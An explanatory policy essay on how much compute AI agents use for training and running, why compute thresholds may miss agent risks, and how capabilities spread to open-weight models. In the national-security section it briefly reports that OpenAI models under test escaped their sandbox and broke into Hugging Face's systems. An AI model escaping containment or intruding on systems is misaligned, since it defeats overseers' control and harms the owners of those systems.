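# Compute-intensive and less compute-intensive AI: why AI agents matter for national security

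## Training, running and AI agents: the basic terms

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computing, while running it takes very little by comparison. A developer trains a model once, which can occupy a large data center for months. People then run the finished model one request at a time, on a tiny share of the same hardware. AI agents are models that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, and the computing they use for this is part of running a model. Yet several government rules for AI are based on the amount of computing used in training. It is an open question how well that measure fits the dangers of running agents.

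GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example of compute-intensive AI. OpenAI trained it in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Runs of this size last months. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates that the length of training runs is growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year and will reach a full year around 2029. That trend implies a run of four or five months in 2026, though Epoch's range for when runs will reach a year is wide (2026 to 2036).

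Some models are cheap to run as agents. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a paper on agents that must act while a clock runs, gives the average price per task for several models. GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in OpenAI's GPT-6 line, cost about 51 cents, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost about 3 cents.

### Training

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and software that combines them with input text. The text is split into tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts the next token. All of this is arithmetic, and a single step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second, so FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed. People use "compute" to mean both the operations and the chips that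 do them.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes in unusual detail how the team trained its models. The largest of the six has about 375 billion parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. This stage uses most of the compute. Mid-training adds 1.9 trillion tokens, including longer documents and records of agents at work. In post-training, which took about 13 days, copies of the model practice in environments such as a search engine or a sandbox (a sealed-off computer). An automatic checker scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. A last round of training on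 worked demonstrations fills remaining gaps in the model's abilities.

"Training compute" is the total number of operations across all these stages. By convention, it covers only the run that produced the final model, as *What Carries Forward?* (2026) specifies in its checklist for what developers disclose. It excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, which can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it when experiments are included. Well-known dollar figures can also leave out earlier work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives $5.576 million for the base model under DeepSeek's R1, which excludes earlier research, and about $294,000 for the reinforcement-learning stage that followed.

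### Running

Running a finished model is called inference. Each new token requires a pass through the model's parameters, though most large models now use only some of them. In the big K2-Horizon model, most layers contain 192 "experts", blocks of parameters from which a small routing component selects eight for each token. About 23 billion parameters are active for each token, roughly a sixteenth of the total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the practical rule that the amount of computation depends on the active parameters, while memory has to hold all of them. Such a model therefore needs little computation for its size but still requires hardware with a lot of memory.

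Whose machine a model runs on depends on the developer. OpenAI keeps Astra's parameters on servers it controls and sells access. Other developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. The big K2-Horizon model is a 758-gigabyte download, which fits on one ordinary external drive. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) lists the two models that DeepSeek released in April 2026 at 865 and 160 gigabytes, both under a license that permits nearly any use. Someone who downloads such a model benefits from all the compute used to train it without using any of their own for training. This is inherited training compute, and the developer cannot take it back.

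Compute per run is the compute that one agent uses on one task. Fleet compute is the compute that all copies of an agent use together, and it can be vast even when each run uses little. Krejsa and von Davier write in *Agents of Change*, a Carnegie Mellon University policy brief, that most of the power AI consumes almost certainly now goes to serving users. Many people in the industry had expected training to be the expensive part, with each later use nearly free, as with ordinary software. Models that work through a problem at length before answering undermined that expectation, and agents undermined it further.

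### What an agent does

Krejsa and von Davier define agents as models that could "plan, make decisions, and take actions on their own." A language model can only produce tokens, so it needs a scaffold to take actions. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, keeps a record of the work and runs the model in a loop.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a tennis court for Saturday afternoon, an errand that Axios saw in OpenAI's video demonstration of Astra. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of the available tools, say a calendar and a web browser. The model writes a short plan, then a line in a fixed format that names a tool and gives an instruction for it, in this case to look up Saturday in the calendar. The scaffold looks up the day, adds the result to the end of the record, and sends the whole record back to the model. The person is free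 from two o'clock, so the model writes a call to the browser to open the club's booking page. The page shows a free court at three. The model writes a call to reserve it and then another to reload the page and check that the reservation exists. If there is an error, the loop repeats with a different court. Once there is a confirmation, the model writes a message to the person and the scaffold stops.

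Agents read far more than they write because the record goes back in at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 20,000 at the tenth, or 110,000 in total over ten steps. Services can lower the bill by storing some of the work from earlier passes. Rereading the record is presumably why GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 225,000 input tokens per task in *The World Won't Wait* but only about 6,000 output tokens.

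The same loop works for tasks unrelated to tennis. If a user changes the request and replaces the calendar with a program that scans a network for open connections, the same scaffold will run a model that looks for a way into someone else's computers.

### What national security covers

The danger closest to what AI agents already do well is attacks on computer networks and on the power grids, hospitals and banks that depend on them. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first of its models to get that rating. According to Axios, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Such an attack may not need a hostile person to start it. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models being tested had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of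 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The other dangers are older concerns of defense ministries and intelligence services. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists biological weapons, large-scale influence operations (campaigns to sway a population's opinions, often covertly and from abroad) and threats to stability between states. Espionage is also a concern, because an agent can help steal secrets and because a model is itself worth stealing. A thief who copies its parameters can run it without the developer's restrictions. Another concern is the balance of power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, largely to slow the growth of China's military capabilities.

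These dangers depend on compute in different ways. A single successful run may be enough for a break-in or a usable pathogen design. The balance of power depends on how many chips a country has, what it can train on them and how many agents it can keep working at once. Influence operations fall in between, because producing one convincing message takes little compute, but reaching millions of people requires many messages.

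### Why governments count compute

The case for governing AI through compute predates capable agents. Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities set it out at length in February 2024. They start by observing that more training compute had reliably produced more capable models. Developers had responded by doubling the compute used in notable training runs about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years. Tracking chips was therefore a reasonable way to predict where the most powerful models would come from.

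Chips are also much easier to govern than the other ingredients. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and free countries limit what a state may do to control it. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and look up their speed, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cluster of 20,000 high-end chips is also hard to hide, because it draws more than 25 megawatts and needs an industrial building with heavy cooling, though someone could build one underground.

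These chips also come from very few firms. When the paper appeared, one Dutch company, ASML, built all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of advanced AI chips, and NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs. A government with influence over a handful of companies could therefore withhold chips from a rival. The paper rated the ingredients of AI on how easily a government can detect, measure and deny access to them, and on how concentrated their supply is. Compute scored high on all four, but the finished model scored low on detection and measurement, which matters a good deal for agents.

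Compute also has the advantage that officials can estimate it before a training run starts, whereas they can test a model only once it exists. If they know the cluster's hardware and the plans for the run, one method is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed that the chips actually achieve. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at the second threshold would take a million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days, to reach the first at full speed. At a more realistic 40 percent of top speed, it would take 29 days.

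The other method estimates compute from the model's design. A common approximation is six operations per active parameter per training token. This gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training the big K2-Horizon model. Outsiders use both methods after a model has been trained, with varying confidence. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from its hardware and training time, but labels the estimate low-precision. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI has since estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

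Sastry and colleagues call training compute a high-level proxy for what a model can do. It does not measure danger, and its advocates did not claim that it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds in general, including those in FLOP, as "often imperfect but necessary tools."

The 2024 paper already took into account that running a model requires little compute. It estimated that a single copy might need only a few dozen chips. Authorities could not hope to find every such copy, and one in the wrong hands might do disproportionate harm. The paper therefore called for governments to intervene earlier, at the training run, which is large enough to detect. This reasoning is sound as long as a dangerous model takes a large training run to make, and control over the developer also gives some control over who runs the model.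 The second condition fails when a developer releases the model's weights openly, and the first weakens as training requires less compute.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that small-scale uses of compute could pose major risks and would probably need other remedies. They also advised governments to exclude small-scale computing from compute controls, partly to protect privacy. But a single agent runs on small-scale computing, and a government may learn little by measuring compute if a dangerous use of AI needs only a small amount.

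## How much compute an agent needs

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. These rules of thumb are enough to roughly estimate how much compute an agent uses and compare it with the compute used to train its model.

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

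The two operations are a multiplication and an addition. As a token passes through the model, the chip multiplies a number by each active parameter and adds the product to a running total. Training includes the same forward pass, because the software can only correct a prediction once the model has made one. The software then works backward through the layers. For each parameter, it calculates how the parameter should change and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations to the first two. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the same figures, plus a term for long texts that matters for agents.

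Training a hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If an agent running on this model processes 5 million tokens during one task, that takes 2 × 40 billion × 5 million, or 4 × 10^17 FLOP, about 18 million times less. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly 40 percent of the top speed of NVIDIA's H100, would need about 17 minutes for the agent's run and about 570 years for the training.

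An agent could plausibly use five million tokens on a substantial task. *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, from the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 393 sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from users who opted in. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, so 35 such requests would total about 5 million tokens. The dataset includes only sessions with at least 20 requests, so it leaves out quick tasks.

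### Costs missing from the estimate

A single H100 could not run a model like this in practice, because memory has to hold all the parameters, not only the active ones. The big K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least ten chips. The 17 minutes are best understood as an amount of computation. The actual machine is larger, and it either finishes sooner or serves many users at once.

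Memory also makes output slow. A chip can process thousands of input tokens together, but it has to produce output tokens one at a time and read the active parameters from memory again for each one. If each parameter of the hypothetical model takes one byte, that is 40 gigabytes per token. A chip that reads 4 terabytes a second needs 10 milliseconds to do this, while the arithmetic takes only 0.2 milliseconds. Companies therefore serve many users from the same chips and use each read of the parameters for several of them. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares inference hardware by its memory and chip-to-chip links as well as by FLOP/s. The delay is small for the hypothetical run because the agent writes so little. At 100 tokens a second, 35 outputs of 444 tokens take under three minutes in total.

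Long contexts add computation because the model compares each token it processes with the tokens before it, a step called attention. In the formula that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use, the attention work per token is 2 × layers × width of the attention output × tokens in the context. If the hypothetical model has 60 layers and a width of 8,000, attention would take as much work as the calculations with the parameters once the context reached about 83,000 tokens. At 142,000 tokens, it would take 1.7 times as much, and the simple rule would underestimate the total by a factor of nearly three. Many newer models have attention designs that reduce this work.

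Reusing stored input lowers the estimate by more than that, because the server only has to process the new part of the record at each step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a reuse rate of more than 95 percent for the SemiAnalysis sessions. At 95 percent, the server has to process only about 250,000 of the hypothetical agent's 5 million tokens, and the run takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, but the server needs a lot more memory to hold the stored results.

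The computing done by the agent's tools is missing too. Ordinary processors (CPUs) do this work when an agent compiles a program, runs tests or loads a web page. There is no standard figure for it yet. Roach (2026), in *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*, writes that CPUs became a main focus over the six months to October 2026 as agent workloads evolved, and makes a first attempt to measure this work without a GPU.

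These corrections matter a great deal to someone buying hardware, but less for the comparison with training. Even if they raised the compute needed for a run a hundredfold, training the hypothetical model would still take 180,000 times as much compute as the run.

### One run, the training behind it, and the whole fleet

A single run of an AI agent needs little compute, but the training it depends on needs a lot, as do all agents taken together.

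Running a model once takes little compute, and the amount grows more slowly than the compute used to train it. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, Epoch AI) gives the rule of thumb that a single inference takes about the square root of the training compute, though this varies a lot between models. By this rule, a model trained with 100 times more compute needs only about 10 times as much compute to run. This is because developers use the extra compute both to add parameters and to train on more text, and the extra text doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished model.

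Inherited training compute is large for any capable agent. Each run of the hypothetical model relies on the 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP its developer used to train it, and the largest models took many times more. This limits who can make such a model, but not who can run one once the weights are available.

Fleet compute generally exceeds training compute for popular models. Running the hypothetical agent 18 million times takes as much compute as training its model. A service with a million such runs a day would reach that total in less than three weeks. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite company reports that, even before agents, inference took 60 percent of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. Agents have since changed both the amount and the kind of traffic, and Quilici and colleagues write that long agent sessions now dominate the inference that companies run for customers.

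Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents could run around the clock. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component in AI chips, for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300 manufacturers could build. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents with the most capable current models, and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye do not estimate whether there is useful work for so many agents, and delays in building data centers could keep some of the chips from being used on time.

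The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). But when Sevilla (2026) compared supply and demand in May, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. OpenAI's research staff are an extreme case. Their spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, was roughly doubling every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. That can't go on for long, since doubling every month for a year would multiply spending by 4,096.

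For fleets, then, counting chips is informative: it tells a government who could run 10 million agents.

### More thinking and more attempts

The hypothetical run had a fixed length, but users can give an agent more compute. A model often does better when it reasons for longer before it acts or tries a task several times. Researchers call this inference scaling, and it is the main reason to doubt that compute per run will stay small.

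Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential scaling, in which the model extends or revises one line of reasoning, from parallel scaling, in which it produces many independent answers and some procedure selects among them. Some methods combine the two by branching from promising partial answers. Researchers commonly find that accuracy rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. If going from 5 million tokens to 50 million adds ten percentage points, then adding another ten requires increasing the total to 500 million. For the hypothetical model, 500 million tokens takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 28 hours on the one chip. At this rate, each further ten-point gain takes ten times as much compute as the last, though the first few are within reach of almost anyone.

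If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds only 5 percent of the time therefore has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Fifty hypothetical runs would take 14 hours on the one chip.

Attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure is usually lower, and if p is zero, no number of attempts will help. Someone or something also has to recognize a success. An agent can easily do this itself for a program with automatic tests, but when a plan's result appears only after months of laboratory work, 50 candidates may be hardly more useful than one. Failures also need to be harmless. An agent can safely fail a coding exercise 49 times, but 49 failed break-ins might alert the people defending the network.

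### Exchanging training for inference

If more inference makes a model better, a smaller model with a lot of inference may match a larger one. A developer could then stay below a rule's training-compute threshold and make up the difference with inference. Villalobos and Atkinson tried to measure this tradeoff in 2023, using evidence from five techniques. The table gives their estimates and, in the last column, how each would change the hypothetical 17-minute run.

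| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra compute per run | Run on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 times less | 10 to 100 times more | 3 to 28 hours |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 times less | 100 to 1,000 times more | 28 hours to 12 days |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times less | 100,000 to 1 million times more | 3 to 32 years |

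The first row excludes tasks that depend on particular facts or very specific skills. A model can't reason its way to a fact that was missing from its training data, though an agent can sometimes look it up. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the exchange in the last row only for coding problems and formal mathematical proofs. In that row, one run takes more compute than training the small model did, so it's not true that a run takes little compute. But even a run that takes 32 years on one chip would take only 28 hours on 10,000 chips, which a large company or a government could arrange.

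Developers can also use more training compute to reduce inference compute, and companies with many users have good reason to do so. They can train a smaller model on more text than would make the best use of training compute alone, and the compute saved in use makes up for the extra training. Compared with DeepMind's Chinchilla model, a model trained with 100 times as much compute could need a tenth of the inference compute for the same performance. Developers can also remove a model's least important parameters and retrain the rest. In image models, at the largest scale tested, this cut inference compute by a factor of about 10 and took about five times the training compute.

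A company that serves millions of people can't afford to spend 100 times the usual compute on every request, but someone with a single valuable target can. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected that the few users willing to pay would have much more capable versions of public models. A safety test that gives a model an ordinary compute budget may miss what a determined user could get it to do with more.

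These estimates started from models like GPT-4, which did little reasoning before they answered. Current models already reason at length, so they have probably made some of the possible trade of inference compute for training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a more recent paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To reach 70 percent, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

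That is 14 times as many tokens, near the bottom of the range in the table's first row. The gap in compute is probably smaller. By the square-root rule, the model with a tenth of the training needs about a third as much compute per token, so it would use only four or five times as much compute to run. This is only one benchmark, but on these figures, making up for less training takes less extra compute than Villalobos and Atkinson expected.

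The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar exchange rate in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, this substitution works only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten, and returns diminish beyond it. On suitable tasks, a developer could stay under a training threshold and use more inference to match a model trained with 10 or perhaps 100 times the compute, but it could not replace a frontier model with a tiny one for general use.

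Inference scaling also has a security benefit. If the best performance requires a lot of compute for every task, a copy of the weights is less useful to someone without many chips. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, concludes that rapid growth in the inference used for deployed models would somewhat reduce the importance of open-weight models. He adds that the effects depend on where the inference is used, since developers can also use it internally to train the next model.

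### Whether costs rise with task length

Agents are taking on longer tasks, and longer tasks need more tokens. The research organization METR measures a task's length by how long skilled humans need to do it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons have grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether part of that growth came from spending more on each attempt. He noted that over seven years, models' parameter counts had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold.

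Ord used a METR chart that plots models' time horizons against cost. He divided the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the hours it would take a human, which gives an hourly rate to compare with wages. On each model's curve, he marked the point with the lowest hourly rate and the point where the curve is so flat that spending 10 percent more extends the time horizon by only 1 percent.

The models' lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 an hour for the human engineers. Rates were far higher near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that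 hourly costs were rising exponentially, and warned that METR's trend might partly reflect unsustainable spending.

He acknowledged that the chart had few models, that some of the curves turned upward at the end for technical reasons, and that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from an older, more expensive one. A bigger problem is that the chart's costs are spending limits per task. A model's horizon at a given limit depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those tasks. Dividing it by the shorter horizon then inflates the hourly rate. In METR's run-by-run data, successful attempts near a model's horizon typically cost about 3 percent of what a human would be paid, and this share has not risen from one model to the next. Successful attempts may cost less than failed ones, so 3 percent could be too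 low for a typical attempt. Still, the evidence that longer tasks cost more in total is much stronger than the evidence that they cost more per hour of work.

Because agents sometimes fail, the relevant figure is cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. *Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model that builds on other work by Ord, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed interval. If that interval is two hours and an attempt costs 3 percent of the human price, an eight-hour task succeeds one time in 16, and a success costs 48 percent of the human price. A 12-hour task succeeds one time in 64, which makes the agent almost twice as expensive as the human. Halving the price of tokens would add only two hours to the longest task the agent can do for less than a human, while doubling the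 interval would double that length.

The author later revised this model after a comment from Ord. Its central assumption is that mistakes occur at a steady rate and each one ruins the attempt. This is harsh, because an agent that tests its work as it goes can find and fix a mistake. The comparison with wages is also wrong for many national security cases. An intelligence service may have too few people who can do the job, or none, and $350 an hour would not deter it.

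### What long runs cost in 2026

The best-documented long run is a piece of ordinary software engineering. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to another one, Rust. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work and finished in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner had expected a rewrite to take a small team a full year, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

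The agents read 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 72 billion tokens of stored input, and wrote 690 million tokens (Willison 2026). At public prices this would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and didn't have to pay. Three engineers each working 2,000 hours over a year would cost about $720,000 at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026, and Willison reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

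Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so any figure for the compute is a guess. On the hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters, the new input and the output together would take about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 1,300 times the compute of the 17-minute run, but still less than a ten-thousandth of the training compute. It would keep one chip busy for about 15 days. If Fable 5 has ten times as many active parameters, the work would take 150 days on one chip, or a day and a half on 100 chips. Output speed would limit a single agent more than compute would. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need 80 days to write 690 million tokens, so Sumner had many working in parallel.

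Costs per task range from a few cents or half a dollar for the short tasks in *The World Won't Wait* to $165,000 for the Bun rewrite. In a controlled test, an open-weight model hacked versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Small companies and criminal groups can afford most of this range, and even the Bun rewrite would be a minor expense for a government.

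The Bun rewrite was also well suited to agents. The old version worked, so the agents could compare the new code with it and run automatic tests after every change. Additional inference helps most when work can be checked this easily and reliably. Some kinds of hacking can be too, because an attacker can often build a copy of the target software and try an exploit on it in private until it works.

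## How capabilities spread to cheaper hardware

Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, and models at that level can run on cheaper hardware. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from 2025, used about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023. It scores 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, compared with 126 for GPT-4. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

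The number of people who can run a capable agent therefore grows even when chip sales don't. The effect on security depends on how quickly that number grows and how far ahead the largest developers are by the time everyone else can run such an agent.

### What makes a capability cheaper

Cleaner data, better model designs and better procedures for adjusting the parameters let developers train a model to the same performance with fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The rate for recent AI models is uncertain, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. One difficulty in comparing models is that DeepSeek-V3.2 reasons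 at length and GPT-4 did not, so the extra compute needed to run the newer model offsets part of the saving in training.

Developers have also increasingly used extra training to make models cheaper to run. Training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's outputs. The developer sends the large model many questions, saves its answers and written reasoning, discards the wrong answers, and trains the small model to predict the rest token by token. This gives the small model worked solutions that would otherwise take a great deal of trial and error to find. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 47 percent on the GPQA Diamond science questions in data from Epoch AI. A version of the same size that DeepSeek trained on outputs from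 its R1 model scored 62 percent. A few months later, DeepSeek got 61 percent from a model with 8 billion parameters, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored seven months before.

Distillation also works on models whose weights are secret. Anyone who can buy enough answers from a closed model can train a new model on them, though developers usually forbid this. The new model then gets some of the benefit of the compute used to train the closed one.

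Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, often 4 instead of the 16 that many models use. Because 4 bits allow only 16 values, the software splits the parameters into small blocks, saves a scale for each block, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of 16 steps on that scale. Thirty billion parameters take 60 GB at 16 bits and about 15 GB at 4 bits. *Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that a graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs 48 GB or more. Quantization also speeds up output, because the chip has fewer bytes to read for each token, but the rounding adds a small error to every parameter.

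Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond in April 2025. A conventional Qwen3 model of similar size, released the same day, scored 67 percent but used roughly ten times the computation per token. By July, better training had raised the sparse model's score to 71 percent. Quantization complements sparse design because it saves memory.

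A better scaffold can improve an agent's performance without changing the model. It can run tests after every edit, shorten a record that has grown too long, or stop an agent that keeps repeating the same command. Building one takes ordinary programming, and others can copy it for free once somebody publishes it.

AI chips are also getting cheaper. The number of operations per second that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and Pilz and colleagues add that chips designed for shorter number formats gained up to another factor of ten. Bogaart and colleagues write that chips' performance in running models can improve much more than their FLOP/s. The combined result is lower prices for users. According to Epoch AI, the price per token at a constant level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

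### The access effect and the performance effect

These savings multiply. If a new method needs a third of the operations and a new chip does twice as many per dollar, the cost falls to a sixth. Pilz and colleagues write this as a chain of two functions:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into operations, and the outer function, f_a, converts operations into performance. As both improve over time, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which benefits the largest developers too (the performance effect).

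Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion today. One developer can spend that much on a training run, a smaller company can spend $10 million, and an individual can spend $10,000. Suppose also that training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, the low end of Barnett's range, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. The cost then falls 18-fold every two years, to $56 million after two years, $3.1 million after four and $9,500 after eight. The company can afford to train the model after a little over three years, and the individual after eight.

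By the time the company gets there, the large developer's $1 billion buys a training run that would have cost $100 billion at the start. The developer began with 100 times the company's budget and still has 100 times its effective compute. Faster progress doesn't change that ratio, but it does shorten the wait:

waiting time in years = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly gain per dollar)

| Yearly gain from training methods | Yearly gain per dollar, with cheaper chips | Wait for the $10 million company | Wait for the $10,000 individual |
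|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.2 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 14-fold | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 60-fold | 85-fold | 1 year | 2.6 years |

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually encounter a dangerous capability first and that others will follow. Governments should therefore watch the large developers closely and use the time before others follow to prepare. The lead may be wider than in the example, because leading developers publish less and less about their methods and raise their spending every year. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

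Some dangerous capabilities may not appear first at large developers. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. A small developer could therefore train a specialized biological model that is dangerous.

More importantly, most people don't have to train a model themselves, as the individual in the example does. Once a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, an individual who can rent a small cluster can run it without waiting eight years. The wait depends mostly on when somebody with a large budget decides to release a model, which is why the lags researchers measure are in months.

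### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model, one whose weights are private, that reached an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI does this with its own index, while *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an estimate based on the length of the tasks that agents can complete.

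Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro across several fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's separate hacking index to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

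| Measurement | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of agent tasks | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
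| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

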